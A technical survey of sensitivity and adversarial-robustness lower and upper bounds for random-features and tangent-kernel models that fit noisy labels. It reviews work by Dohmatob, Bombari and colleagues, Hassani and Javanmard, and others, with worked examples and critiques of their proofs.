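When a linear model fits n noisy labels, its gradient is at least of order √n, because every label adds a new direction to the weight vector. In 2021 Dohmatob extended this result to random-features and tangent-kernel models. Let ε be the gap between the noise floor and the training error. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the Sobolev seminorm (the root-mean-square gradient) is at least of the following order:

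| Model | Assumption | Lower bound | Matching upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, infinite width | n below a fixed fraction of d | ε√n | for ReLU random features |
| Random features, k neurons | k proportional to d | ε√n | yes |
| Tangent kernel, k neurons | k proportional to d, n at least of order k | ε√(n/k) | none |

The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the labels are a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise. The paper has only one version, from June 2021, and a few steps in its proofs need repair.

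### Functions built from the training samples

The theorems concern functions of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

with one coefficient per training sample. These functions make up a space of at most n dimensions, however wide the network is. It is the span of the kernel at the training points.

The minimum-norm interpolator lies in the span, with c = K⁻¹y if the starting function is zero. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weight norm to the squared error, has the solution c = (K + τI)⁻¹y, where τ is proportional to the penalty coefficient. Gradient descent from zero also stays in the span at every step.

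As with the minimum-norm interpolator, any part of the weight vector perpendicular to the training samples' feature vectors adds length without changing the fit. A method that minimizes a training loss plus an increasing function of the weight norm therefore sets this part to zero, whatever the loss (the representer theorem). Dohmatob also lists every interpolating function as a member of the span, which is a slip, because an interpolating solution with a nonzero perpendicular part lies outside it.

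### From noise to weights to gradients

Take a model f(x) = b·Φ(x) with p features. The proof first finds a lower bound on the gradient in terms of how much the output varies between inputs. On the unit sphere, the Poincaré inequality states that

mean-square gradient ≥ (d − 1) · Var f(x),

where the variance is over random inputs. In high dimension, a modest variation in the output thus requires a steep function. Linear functions satisfy the inequality with equality. In the earlier example with 400 samples in 1000 dimensions, predictions at new inputs had a typical size of 0.82, and 0.82 × √999 is about 25.8, the norm of the weight vector.

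The variance equals bᵀ Cov(Φ(x)) b, which is at least λ‖b‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix. If λ is well above zero, a long weight vector b always produces an output that varies. This step depends on the form of the model. The narrow caps that fit noise with almost no mean-square gradient also have almost no variance, so a positive λ rules them out unless their weights are small.

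Fitting noise requires large weights. No function has an expected error below the noise floor, so if a model's training error is ε below the floor, its expected error is at least ε higher than its training error. Let T be the average squared length of the feature vector. A standard generalization bound limits the difference between the two errors to about B√(T/n) for all weight vectors of norm at most B. The norm of the model's weights must therefore be at least about ε√(n/T).

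A short calculation shows where the √n comes from. As in Bubeck and Sellke's proof, the average product of f(xᵢ) and the noise zᵢ must be at least about ε/2. For f = b·Φ, this average is the inner product of b with the vector

(1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ Φ(xᵢ).

The n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a vector of length about σ√(T/n), where σ² is the noise floor. The inner product of this vector with b cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so ‖b‖ is at least about (ε/2σ)√(n/T).

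Putting the three inequalities together gives a Sobolev seminorm of at least order

ε √(n/α), with α = T/(dλ).

Dohmatob calls α the condition number of the feature map. Multiplying all features by a constant does not change α. For the linear model Φ(x) = x, T is 1 and λ is 1/d, so α = 1.

The bound also applies to models that cannot fit every label. With d = 1000 and coin-flip labels, the linear least-squares solution (the minimum-norm one when n is below d) gives these values:

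| Samples n | Training error | ε√n | Norm of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 20 | 25.8 |
| 900 | 0 | 30 | 94 |
| 1100 | 0.09 | 30 | 101 |
| 2000 | 0.50 | 22 | 32 |
| 4000 | 0.75 | 16 | 18 |

Away from n = d, the bound is close to the actual norm. Near n = d the norm is several times larger.

### Random features with k neurons

For a random-features model, the condition number depends on two properties of the activation function. In high dimension, a feature φ(w·x) behaves like a linear function of x plus a nonlinear part that acts like independent noise. If the rows of the matrix W are the first-layer weight vectors, each of length 1, then for ReLU

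d · Cov(Φ(x)) ≈ β₁ WWᵀ + β₂ I,

with β₁ = 0.25 for the linear part and β₂ ≈ 0.09 for the nonlinear part. (Dohmatob writes β⋆ for β₂.) The nonlinear part keeps every eigenvalue at about 0.09 or more, even when k exceeds d and WWᵀ is singular. The average squared length T is k/(2d). So α is at most of order k/d, and the bound is of order ε√(nd/k). When k is proportional to d, this is ε√n.

The theorem still applies to an activation with no nonlinear part if k is below a fixed fraction of d. For an even activation such as |t|, the nonlinear part alone is enough for the theorem to apply.

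Dohmatob also states a version for any given first-layer weights, random or not:

Sobolev seminorm ≥ order ε √(nd) · √(dλ) / ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared first-layer weights. One can compute both λ and ‖W‖ from inputs without labels. Dohmatob suggests using the bound to evaluate trained networks, but it fails if the first layer was trained on the same noisy labels. The linear example provides a counterexample. Take a network with one neuron and the identity activation, and let its weight vector have length 1 and point along the minimum-norm interpolator. With an output weight of 25.8 it fits all 400 labels, and its gradient is 25.8. The formula would require a gradient of order √(400 × 1000), or about 630. The calculation above shows what goes wrong: the noise no longer cancels in the average of zᵢΦ(xᵢ) if the features were chosen to match it. The bound is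 safe for first-layer weights that are independent of the labels, such as random weights or weights pretrained on other data.

### The tangent kernel with k neurons

The tangent-kernel model has features φ′(wⱼ·x)x and kd parameters. If the slope of φ is at most 1, T is at most k. Dohmatob argues that dλ is at least a constant, so α is at most of order k and the bound is ε√(n/k).

The argument for λ has a gap. It computes the covariance as if φ′(wⱼ·x) and x were independent, but the first is a function of the second. With φ(t) = t²/2 and output weights of 1, for example, changing w₁ by w₂ and w₂ by −w₁ changes the linearized output by

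(w₂·x)(w₁·x) − (w₁·x)(w₂·x) = 0.

The smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero, whereas Dohmatob's formula gives a positive value when k is below d. One can leave weight changes with no effect out of the count, but a complete proof would also have to exclude changes with a very small effect. The rate √(n/k) for the Lipschitz constant follows from the universal law of robustness, but the same rate for the Sobolev seminorm depends on excluding those changes.

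For the minimum-norm interpolator, Dohmatob states the same bound in a different range of sizes, with k at most of order d, d at most of order n, and n smaller than kd by a factor of a power of log d. Montanari and Zhong proved that the kernel matrix is invertible in this range, so the model can fit every label.

### Comparison with the universal law

The universal law gives √(nd/p) for a model with p parameters, which is √(nd/k) for random features and √(n/k) for the tangent kernel. Dohmatob's finite-width bounds have the same rates, so they are no tighter than the universal law. In 2023 Bombari and colleagues criticized the universal law because it cannot distinguish between models. The finite-width rates have the same weakness, since they depend on the model only through its number of parameters.

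The finite-width bounds could not be tighter because of how α is defined. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is at most the average eigenvalue, which is at most T/p. Hence α is at least p/d, and ε√(n/α) is at most ε√(nd/p) for any features.

Unlike the universal law, which guarantees only a steep slope somewhere, the finite-width bounds guarantee a gradient that is large on average over the data.

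The finite-width theorems also require k to be proportional to d. They leave open the case where k is far above nd. In that case √(nd/k) is below 1, and neither result rules out a smooth random-features model.

Dohmatob (2021) points out in a short companion abstract, *Nonrobust memorization in two-layer neural networks*, that two of the bounds are much larger than the √(n/k) that Bubeck and colleagues conjectured. For finite random features, the bound is larger because the first layer is frozen. The model can adjust only its k output weights, whereas the conjecture allows all kd first-layer weights to adapt to the data.

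### Infinite width

With infinitely many features, the smallest eigenvalue λ is zero and the bound ε√(n/α) becomes vacuous. This is expected, because an infinitely wide network can represent functions much like the narrow caps. A lower bound must therefore use the fact that training reaches only functions in the span of the kernel.

On the sphere, the infinite-width kernels have the form K(x, x′) = κ(x·x′) for some function κ of one variable. Dohmatob assumes that κ has three continuous derivatives at zero and that κ′(0) is not zero, which excludes even activations. Random inputs in high dimension have inner products of only about 1/√d, so at a typical new input

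f(x) ≈ constant + κ′(0) (Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ)·x.

The model is nearly linear there, with weight vector κ′(0) Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ. If n is below d, the training inputs point in independent directions and cannot cancel, so the length of Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ is at least about (1 − √(n/d))‖c‖. The model's outputs on the training set are Kc, and to fit the noise they must be close to the label vector y, whose length is of order √n. If the largest eigenvalue of K is bounded, ‖c‖ is therefore at least of order √n, and so is the length of the gradient. This version of the argument, from the paper's appendix, has no logarithmic factors.

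Dohmatob's proof that the largest eigenvalue is bounded does not work for ReLU random features. Their kernel matrix has entries of about 1/π or larger, so its largest eigenvalue is at least about n/π. This large eigenvalue comes from a constant added to every entry, which affects only the average prediction. Subtracting the averages from the labels and the predictions removes the large eigenvalue, and the rest of the proof then works.

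The linear approximation also gives actual values. For the ReLU tangent kernel, scaled so that K(x, x) = 1, the kernel matrix is close to ½XXᵀ + ½I. The linear part of the interpolator is then the ridge-regression solution of an ordinary linear model with τ = 1. The nonlinear part of the kernel fits the remainder of each label with a bump around its own sample, and these bumps have almost no effect at typical new inputs. For 400 coin-flip labels in 1000 dimensions, the typical sensitivities are:

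| Interpolator | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 25.8 |
| ReLU random features, infinite width | 14.8 |
| ReLU tangent kernel, infinite width | 9.4 |

All three grow in proportion to √n when n is well below d. The nonlinear part of the kernel makes the model less steep by a constant factor but does not change the rate.

### Upper bounds

For infinitely wide ReLU random features, the distance between the feature vectors of two inputs is at most the distance between the inputs, so the Lipschitz constant is at most the weight norm √(yᵀK⁻¹y). When n is below a fixed fraction of d, the eigenvalues of K stay above a positive constant, so this norm is at most of order √n. In the example with 400 samples, it is about 27. The same argument does not apply to the ReLU tangent kernel, because its features change abruptly when a neuron switches on or off.

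For random features of finite width, Dohmatob shows that the Sobolev seminorm is of the same order as the norm of the output weights when k is proportional to d. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, had already derived a formula for that norm in the limit where n, d and k grow in proportion. Together, these results imply that the seminorm is of order √n for any fixed ridge penalty, including zero, except that it grows faster than √n when n = k and the penalty is zero.

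The abstract of Dohmatob's paper calls all the lower bounds tight, but the paper contains no upper bound for the finite-width tangent kernel.

### Experiments

Dohmatob tested the bounds on synthetic data whose labels were w₀·x plus Gaussian noise. The vector w₀ had length 1, and the standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The activations were ReLU, tanh, |t| and the Gaussian error function (erf), which is shaped like tanh.

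| Model | d | k | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | 50 | 40 | 20 to 3020, in steps of 100 |
| Random features | 300 | 100 to 1000, in steps of 50 | 200 to 1000, in steps of 100 |
| Both, infinite width | 500 | infinite | 100 to 1000, in steps of 100 |

In the finite-width experiments, Dohmatob drew 10 datasets for each setting and 15 sets of first-layer weights for each dataset, then fitted the model with ridge penalties of 0, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The infinite-width models had no penalty. Dohmatob estimated the Sobolev seminorm from the gradients at 500 new random inputs.

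With ReLU activation, the seminorm rose at least linearly with ε√n for random features and for both infinite-width models, and with ε√(n/k) for the finite tangent kernel. With the activation |t| at infinite width, the seminorm stayed flat as n grew. These results support the dependence on n. In the tangent-kernel experiment, √(n/k) ranged from 0.7 to 8.7, but the width k was always 40, so the experiment does not test whether the gradient shrinks like 1/√k. Half of the infinite-width settings had n above d, outside the range of the theorem.

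### Peaks in sensitivity

Between these trends, the finite-width models showed sharp peaks. In the tangent-kernel experiment, the seminorm peaked near n = kd = 2000 for all four activations, where the number of samples equals the number of parameters and the model can only just fit every label.

The linear model has the same kind of peak at n = d. Just below the threshold, the kernel matrix K has eigenvalues close to zero, so K⁻¹ produces very large weights. Above the threshold, the model can no longer fit every label, and more of the noise averages out as the number of samples grows.

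The test error peaked at the same values of n as the seminorm. Statisticians call this pattern in the test error double descent, or multiple descent if there are several peaks. The agreement is unsurprising for models that fit mostly noise, since both quantities grow with the weight norm. The variance of the output adds directly to the test error, and by the Poincaré inequality, a large variance implies a large gradient.

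With tanh and erf, Dohmatob observed a second peak at a smaller n. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020), which studies the test error of random-features models, offers an explanation. The linear part of the features depends on only d input coordinates, so it has its own threshold at n = d. The nonlinear part acts like a built-in ridge penalty and flattens the peak there. The closer the activation is to linear, the weaker this penalty and the sharper the peak. The paper measures linearity by squaring the activation's average slope and dividing by the average of the squared activation. For standard Gaussian inputs, this ratio is 0 for |t|, 0.5 for ReLU and about 0.93 for tanh.

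In Dohmatob's experiments it was even closer to 1 for tanh. The weight vectors and the inputs both had length 1, so with d = 300 a typical wⱼ·x was only about 0.06, where tanh is nearly linear. The peak at n = d also requires a lot of label noise. d'Ascoli and colleagues found it with tanh when the noise variance was five times the signal variance, but not when it was half. Dohmatob plotted the peaks for noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its variance, 0.04, is twelve times that of the signal w₀·x when d = 300 and twice when d = 50.

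Two of Dohmatob's peak locations differ from those given here. For random features with d = 300 and k = 600, the paper's text describes a peak at n = d for all four activations and another at n = k for tanh and erf. The text probably swaps the two locations, because the paper's theorem implies a peak at n = k for all four. In the tangent-kernel experiment, Dohmatob puts the second peak for tanh and erf at n = k = 40. But if φ′ is nearly constant, all k blocks of the feature map are nearly copies of x, and the threshold should be at n = d = 50. The experiment varies n in steps of 100, which is too coarse to distinguish 40 from 50.

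Of these peaks, only the one at n = k for random features without a ridge penalty has been proved. It follows from the norm formula of Mei and Montanari, who also showed that the test error diverges at this point as the penalty goes to zero. Dohmatob did not explain the random-features peak at n = d or either of the tangent-kernel peaks.

Ridge penalties lowered the seminorm in all of Dohmatob's finite-width experiments and flattened the peaks. The lower bound still holds, because a penalty reduces the gradient by raising the training error, which shrinks ε. Early stopping does the same. In the linear example with 400 samples, a penalty with τ = 1 reduces the norm of w from 25.8 to 9.4 and raises the training error from 0 to 0.33. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that a penalty suppresses the test error peak at n = k but has little effect on the one at n = d, which the nonlinear part of the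 activation has already flattened. Dohmatob's tanh features had almost no nonlinear part, which may be why an explicit penalty made such a difference there.

Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues later found similar peaks in a different measure, the Boolean mean dimension (*The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, 2024). To compute it, they give a model random inputs with coordinates of +1 and −1, add up the average squared effects of flipping each coordinate, and divide the sum by the variance of the output. The result is 1 for every linear function, however steep, so a peak means that the function has become less linear, whereas a peak in the Sobolev seminorm may only mean that the function has become steeper.

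Demyanenko and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, to calculate the mean dimension for random features with tanh, n = 3d and labels from a noiseless linear rule. With squared loss and a small ridge penalty, the mean dimension peaks at k = n, where the test error also peaks. Larger penalties lower both peaks. With the penalty that minimizes the test error, the peak in the test error disappears, but the mean dimension still rises and falls as the width grows. When n is much larger than both k and d, a second peak appears near k = d.

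Demyanenko and colleagues also found the main peak in two fully trained networks. One was a two-layer tanh network trained on 20,000 MNIST images with 20% of the labels randomized, and the other was ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% randomized. In both, the peak appeared near the smallest size at which the network could fit its training set. For the two-layer network, they counted how many randomly chosen pixels had to change sign before a correct prediction became wrong. The count was lowest at the widths where the mean dimension was highest. Because the pixels were chosen at random, the count measures robustness to noise rather than to an adversary.

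## Random features stay sensitive at any width

The universal law and Dohmatob's finite-width bound leave open the possibility of a smooth random-features model with far more than nd neurons. In 2023 Bombari and colleagues ruled this out for a wide range of sample sizes. Suppose the number of neurons k is much larger than both n and d, and n is much smaller than d^(3/2). Then, with high probability, the minimum-norm interpolator has a sensitivity of at least order n^(1/6) at a new input, however large k is.

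The sixth root of n grows slowly, from 4.6 at 10,000 samples to 10 at a million. But n^(1/6) is the smallest value the proof gives over the allowed range of n, and the value is larger over most of that range.

The proof and the formulas below use inputs of norm √d and first-layer weights whose entries have variance 1/d. The output weights start at zero.

### What the theorem assumes

| Assumption | Role in the proof |
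|---|---|
| The inputs are independent, with norm √d and mean zero, and smooth functions of them concentrate as in the universal law | Different inputs are nearly perpendicular, and averages over inputs are predictable |
| The activation is smooth and not linear | The nonlinear part makes the kernel matrix invertible, so the model can fit every label |
| The activation has a linear component: its average slope μ under a standard Gaussian input is not zero | Every training sample leaves a trace in the gradient at a new input |
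| The labels contain independent noise with mean zero and constant variance σ² | The contributions of different samples to the gradient cannot cancel systematically |
| k is much larger than n and d | Sums over neurons are close to their averages |
| n is much smaller than d^(3/2) | An error from centring the features stays small |

Tanh meets the conditions on the activation, and so does softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of ReLU. Activations that are even functions, such as t², do not, because their average slope is zero.

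### Label noise turns sensitivity into a matrix norm

The gradient of the interpolator at a test point z is

∇f(z) = A y, with A = ∇Φ(z)ᵀ Φᵀ K⁻¹.

The matrix A has d rows and n columns. It depends on the inputs and the random weights but not on the labels. Its i-th column is what one unit of label i adds to the gradient at z.

Write the label vector as y = g + ξ, where g holds the best possible predictions and ξ the noise. Averaging over the noise gives

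E‖Ay‖² = ‖Ag‖² + σ²‖A‖²,

where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. So whatever pattern the labels follow, it cannot on average cancel the part of the gradient that comes from noise. The noise part adds up independent contributions in many directions, so it also stays close to its average for a typical draw. The sensitivity is therefore at least of order √d · σ‖A‖.

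### The kernel and the interaction matrix

We still need to show that A is large. A is the product of ∇Φ(z)ᵀΦᵀ and K⁻¹, and multiplying by K⁻¹ divides the Frobenius norm by at most the largest eigenvalue of K.

Applied directly, this observation can give a useless bound, because K can have one very large eigenvalue that concerns only the average of the labels, as the infinite-width ReLU kernel matrix does. Bombari and colleagues remove it by subtracting from each feature its average over inputs. The product of the feature gradient at z with these centred features is the interaction matrix,

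I(z) = ∇Φ(z)ᵀ Φ̃ᵀ,

where Φ̃ is the matrix of centred features. Up to an error of order √(n + d)/d, the norm of A is then at least the norm of I(z) divided by the largest eigenvalue of the centred kernel matrix Φ̃Φ̃ᵀ.

The largest eigenvalue of the centred kernel matrix is at most of order k(n + d)/d. The linear part of the features contributes about μ²(k/d)XXᵀ to this matrix, where the rows of X are the training inputs, and the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is of order n + d. The nonlinear part adds only a term of order k to the bound.

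The i-th column of the interaction matrix is

Σⱼ φ′(wⱼ·z) φ̃(wⱼ·xᵢ) wⱼ,

where φ̃ is the activation minus its mean. A new input z is nearly perpendicular to xᵢ, so the factor φ′(wⱼ·z) has little to do with wⱼ·xᵢ and can be replaced by its average, μ. The remaining terms φ̃(wⱼ·xᵢ)wⱼ do not cancel. With an increasing activation, neurons whose weight vectors lean toward xᵢ have a positive centred output on average, and those that lean away have a negative one, so both kinds push the sum toward xᵢ. The average of one such term is μxᵢ/d. The whole column is therefore about

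μ² (k/d) xᵢ,

which has length μ²k/√d. Random fluctuations in the sum have a length of order √k, which is smaller as long as k is much larger than d. The n columns together give the interaction matrix a norm of about μ²k√(n/d).

If the activation is even, two neurons whose weights have inner products with xᵢ of equal size and opposite sign give the same output on xᵢ, so their terms cancel and the column has no component along xᵢ.

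### Why the width cancels

Leaving out constants, these estimates give a sensitivity of at least

√d · k√(n/d) / (k(n + d)/d) = √n · d/(n + d).

The width k cancels. Doubling the number of neurons doubles both the interaction matrix and the kernel matrix, so the output weights shrink in proportion and the function hardly changes.

When n is larger than d, the result is of order d/√n, which is smallest when n is close to d^(3/2), the upper end of the allowed range. There d = n^(2/3), so d/√n = n^(2/3 − 1/2) = n^(1/6), which is the sixth root in the theorem.

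The limit on n comes from centring. The centring error, once multiplied by √d, changes the sensitivity by about √(n/d) when n exceeds d. With d = 1000 and n = 10,000, this change is about 3, while the main term is 10. The two are equal at n = d^(3/2), and the proof gives no bound beyond that point.

When n is below d, the largest eigenvalue of the centred kernel matrix is only of order k, and the same steps suggest a sensitivity of order √n. Dohmatob found the same rate for k proportional to d and for infinite width. Bombari and colleagues prove only the weaker rate n^(1/6), which holds over the whole range.

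With n = 10,000, d = 1000 and k = 100 million neurons (ten times nd), the interaction matrix has a norm of about 3 × 10⁸ and the centred kernel matrix has a largest eigenvalue of about 10⁹. Multiplying their ratio, 0.3, by √1000 gives an estimated sensitivity of 10, so changing the input by 10% can move the output by about 1. The universal law requires a sensitivity of only √(nd/k), or about 0.3. With 10 billion neurons, this minimum would fall to 0.03, but the estimate for random features would still be 10.

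At infinite width, we can check the constants that these estimates leave out. As with the ReLU kernels in the earlier example, the linear part of the interpolator is a ridge regression on the inputs. For tanh and inputs of norm 1, the built-in ridge penalty is small (τ ≈ 0.075). The last column gives the resulting sensitivity for coin-flip labels in 1000 dimensions.

| Samples n | n^(1/6) | Smaller of √n and d/√n | Tanh, infinite width |
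|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 30,000 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

For a fixed dimension d, sensitivity peaks when the number of training samples n is close to d and then falls as n grows, as it does in the linear model. The theorem implies that widening the model cannot make it robust, but not that adding data always makes it more sensitive.

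### Experiments with tanh and the square

Bombari and colleagues measured the sensitivity of random-features models as they increased the number of neurons. They used synthetic inputs of dimension d = 1000, two classes of MNIST digits, and two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained on 400, 800 or 1600 samples, with either tanh or t² as the activation. Each curve is an average over 10 independent trials.

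With tanh, the sensitivity leveled off as the width grew. With the square, it kept falling.

The infinite-width calculation suggests that the tanh model should be much more sensitive than the square model. For coin-flip labels in 1000 dimensions, the tanh model's limiting sensitivity is about 22, 34 and 32 at the three sample sizes. The square activation has no linear component, and its quadratic part gives a limit of about 2√(n/d), or 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5.

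These experiments agree with the theory that random features stay sensitive as width grows. They can hardly test the exponent, since n^(1/6) only rises from 2.7 to 3.4 between 400 and 1600 samples. The theorem does not cover the image data, because their labels contain little noise. The same contrast between activations still appears there, which suggests that noise matters more for the proof than for the effect.

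In an appendix, Bombari and colleagues make the same comparison between softplus, whose average slope is 1/2, and the cosine, which is even.

### Adversarial training

The results so far concern models that fit every label and ignore attacks during training. Adversarial training instead minimizes the error after an attacker has moved each training input in the worst direction. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives an exact formula for the effect of adversarial training on random-features regression when n, d and k grow in proportion.

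The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the labels are β·x plus Gaussian noise of variance τ², with β of length 1. The activation is ReLU minus its mean. An attacker can move each input by up to ε, both in training and at test time. ε stays constant as d grows, while the inputs have norm about √d, so with d = 100 and ε = 1 the attacker can change an input by a tenth of its length. This fraction shrinks as d grows, but the attacks still matter because a sensitivity of order √n means a gradient of order √(n/d), which stays constant when n and d grow in proportion.

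The worst-case error is difficult to analyze because the attacker's best move depends on which ReLU neurons switch on or off. Hassani and Javanmard show that the switching is negligible. A step of length ε cannot line up with many of the random weight vectors at once, so nearly all neurons stay on the same side of their kink. The error at a training sample under attack is then close to

|y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖.

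The gradient norm is also nearly the same at almost all training inputs, so its root mean square, the Sobolev seminorm, can replace it. Adversarial training thus amounts to adding ε times this seminorm to the size of every training error.

From there, Hassani and Javanmard replace the nonlinear part of each feature by independent Gaussian noise, which leaves the limiting error unchanged. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes then reduces the whole training problem to an optimization over five numbers. The robust error, meaning the expected squared error under attack at a new input, comes out as

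v + 2√(2/π) · a√v + a²,

where v is the ordinary test error and a is the amount by which the attacker can move the output. If v is 1, an attacker who can move the output by 0.5 roughly doubles the error, to 2.05.

Hassani and Javanmard evaluated the formula for many settings and compared it with gradient descent for d = 100 and n = 300, where the two agreed closely. With almost no attack, the robust error shows ordinary double descent: it peaks at k = n, then declines, and is lowest at infinite width. Attacks change this picture:

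- With n = 3d, noiseless labels and ε up to 0.5, the robust error is lowest at a finite width above n and rises again as the model gets wider. With τ² = 0.5, the same happens for ε up to 0.05.
- With ε = 0.1 and 100 or 1000 samples per dimension, the error in one setting increases with k over the entire plotted range.
- With ε of 1 or more, the error rises to a peak at some width above n and then declines, but it always stays above 1 + τ², the error of a model that predicts 0 everywhere.

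The last result, which Hassani and Javanmard call somewhat surprising, is less so given how little even a model that knew β could achieve. Such a model could predict c(β·x), with c chosen to minimize robust error. Without noise and with ε = 1, the best c is 1/2, and the robust error is 0.90, only slightly below the 1 that comes from always predicting 0. Once ε exceeds √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, the best c is 0. With τ² = 0.5, this threshold falls to about 1.02. Against such strong attacks, a model can gain little or nothing from the data, and it can do worse than always predicting 0. The results for weak attacks are better evidence that extra features do harm, because a good predictor exists there and wide models move away from it.

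Adversarial training makes the model less steep by leaving some of the noise unfitted, so the theorem of Bombari and colleagues no longer applies. Hassani and Javanmard similarly suggest that a model with fewer parameters can do better under attack because it cannot fit the training data perfectly and may have a smaller slope.

### Why fitting every label costs accuracy under attack

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that in a fixed dimension, no training method that fits every noisy label can be as accurate under attack as the best method that is free to leave labels unfitted. They assume that the inputs have a density on the unit cube that is bounded above and below, and that the true function can be any function of a given smoothness. Interpolation does not worsen the best achievable rate of convergence when there is no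 attacker, but under attack it adds a term that can be much larger than the rest of the error.

An interpolating function passes through every noisy label. If a training sample lies within the attacker's reach of a test point, the attacker can move the input onto that sample, where the model's error equals the label noise. With several samples in reach, the attacker picks the one with the largest noise. For inputs on a line of length 1 and a reach of 0.001 in either direction, 1000 samples put about 2 within reach, and 10,000 samples put about 20. If the noise has variance 1, the largest squared noise term is typically about 1 among two samples and 4.5 among twenty. More data therefore makes the interpolating model worse under attack, an effect that Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. A model that comes within δ of every label has the same problem, though its error at each sample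 can be smaller by up to δ.

This argument covers every interpolating function, including the narrow caps that the mean-square gradient misses. But it requires training samples close to the test point, and in high dimension there are none. In the earlier example with 400 samples in 1000 dimensions, a perturbation of length 0.04 was enough to change the output by 1, while the nearest training input was more than 1 away. Random-features models are sensitive in this setting because of the linear part of the fit, which extends over the whole sphere.

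### Training on gradients

If the gradients of the true function are available, as they often are in scientific simulations, one could train the model to match them too. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of doing this, again with n, d and k growing in proportion. Each training sample includes its label and the components of the true gradient along a few random directions. The calculation uses the replica method, and its results match simulations with d = 100.

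In the main example, the target depends on a single projection of the input, the labels have no noise, and n is about 2.3 times d. The errors in the function and its gradient both show double descent as the width grows. Adding gradient data shifts the peaks to larger widths because the model has more numbers to fit per sample. Gradient data help mostly when the model has too few neurons to fit its data. For very wide models, they improve the predicted gradient only slightly and make the predicted function worse.

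One directional derivative per sample gives little information about a gradient with d components, which may be why it helps a wide model so little. However, Fisher and colleagues find conditions on the noise and the activation under which gradient data improve the predicted gradient at every width. Their gradient error measures the mismatch along the training directions, so it does not directly measure how far an attacker could change the output.

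### Random features on image data

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (November 2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues reported experiments that seem to contradict this. They trained random-features classifiers on three sets of small grayscale images (Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST) and measured how many test images the classifiers still got right under attack. The features approximated either a Gaussian or a Laplacian kernel.

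With Gaussian features, accuracy under attack was low when there were few features and rose steadily as more were added. With enough features, these classifiers were often more robust than normally trained fully connected and convolutional networks. Attacks that use only the model's outputs reduced accuracy less than attacks that use its gradients, so the measured robustness was not due to gradients that were uninformative to attackers.

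The results for Laplacian features are harder to interpret. Their random weights have a heavy-tailed distribution, which makes gradients less useful for finding attacks, and gradient-free attacks lowered accuracy substantially more than gradient-based ones. Under squared loss, adding features changed accuracy erratically and did not improve it.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether Hassani and Javanmard's analysis holds in practice, and they suspect its assumption that the inputs vary equally in all directions. That assumption is false for images, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Hassani and Javanmard study adversarially trained regression with noisy linear labels. Yadav and colleagues trained random-features classifiers in the ordinary way, with a ridge penalty, on labels with little noise, and measured classification accuracy. An experiment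 that changed only the distribution of the inputs would better test whether that assumption explains the disagreement.

The Gaussian results are also consistent with the theorem of Bombari and colleagues. A model just wide enough to fit its data can be far more sensitive than a very wide one, so robustness can improve over a large range of widths before it levels off. The theorem limits only where robustness levels off, and it applies only to models that fit noise.

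Yadav and colleagues also tested kernels without the random-features approximation. On KMNIST, when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 40/255 of the brightness range, a Gaussian kernel classifier trained with squared loss was 12.5% accurate, while one trained with logistic loss was 73.4% accurate. The logistic classifiers were less accurate on clean images than almost all the other models, which suggests that they fitted the training data less closely. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fit, because Yadav and colleagues tuned the kernel width separately for each loss, and the width also affects how steep the function is.

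## Tangent-kernel models: the activation's symmetry decides

A tangent-kernel model has d parameters per neuron, so with n neurons it has the nd parameters needed to fit n noisy labels smoothly. Whether the fit is then smooth depends on the activation. Bombari and colleagues proved that the fit is smooth for even activations, those with φ(−t) = φ(t). Once the number of neurons k exceeds n, the minimum-norm interpolator's sensitivity at a new input is at most of order √(n/k), up to a logarithmic factor.

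The theorem assumes that the network's output starts at zero and that k is at most of order d. Since n is below k, the number of samples is also at most of order d. The inputs have mean zero and concentrate as in the random-features theorem. The slope φ′ may not jump, which allows t² and the cosine but excludes |t|. The upper bound holds for any labels of bounded size and, unlike the lower bounds, does not require label noise.

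### Where evenness and centred data enter

As in the random-features proof, let the inputs have norm √d and the first-layer weights entries of variance 1/d. The gradient at a new input z is ∇Φ(z)ᵀΦᵀK⁻¹y, and its length is at most a product of three factors:

sensitivity ≤ √d · ‖∇Φ(z)ᵀΦᵀ‖ · (1/λ) · ‖y‖.

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K, and the norm of a matrix is now the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length.

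Two of the factors are the same for all activations of interest. The label vector has length about √n. Each feature vector has squared length of order kd, and λ has the same order as long as kd exceeds n times a power of log n.

The remaining factor is the interaction matrix, here without centring. Its i-th column is the gradient of K(z, xᵢ) in z:

xᵢ Σⱼ φ′(wⱼ·z) φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) + (z·xᵢ) Σⱼ φ″(wⱼ·z) φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) wⱼ.

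When φ is even, its derivative φ′ is odd, so φ′ averages to zero over the random weights. The new input z is nearly perpendicular to xᵢ, so the k terms of the first sum have almost independent signs and add up to about √k. If φ′ had a nonzero average μ, they would add up to about μ²k.

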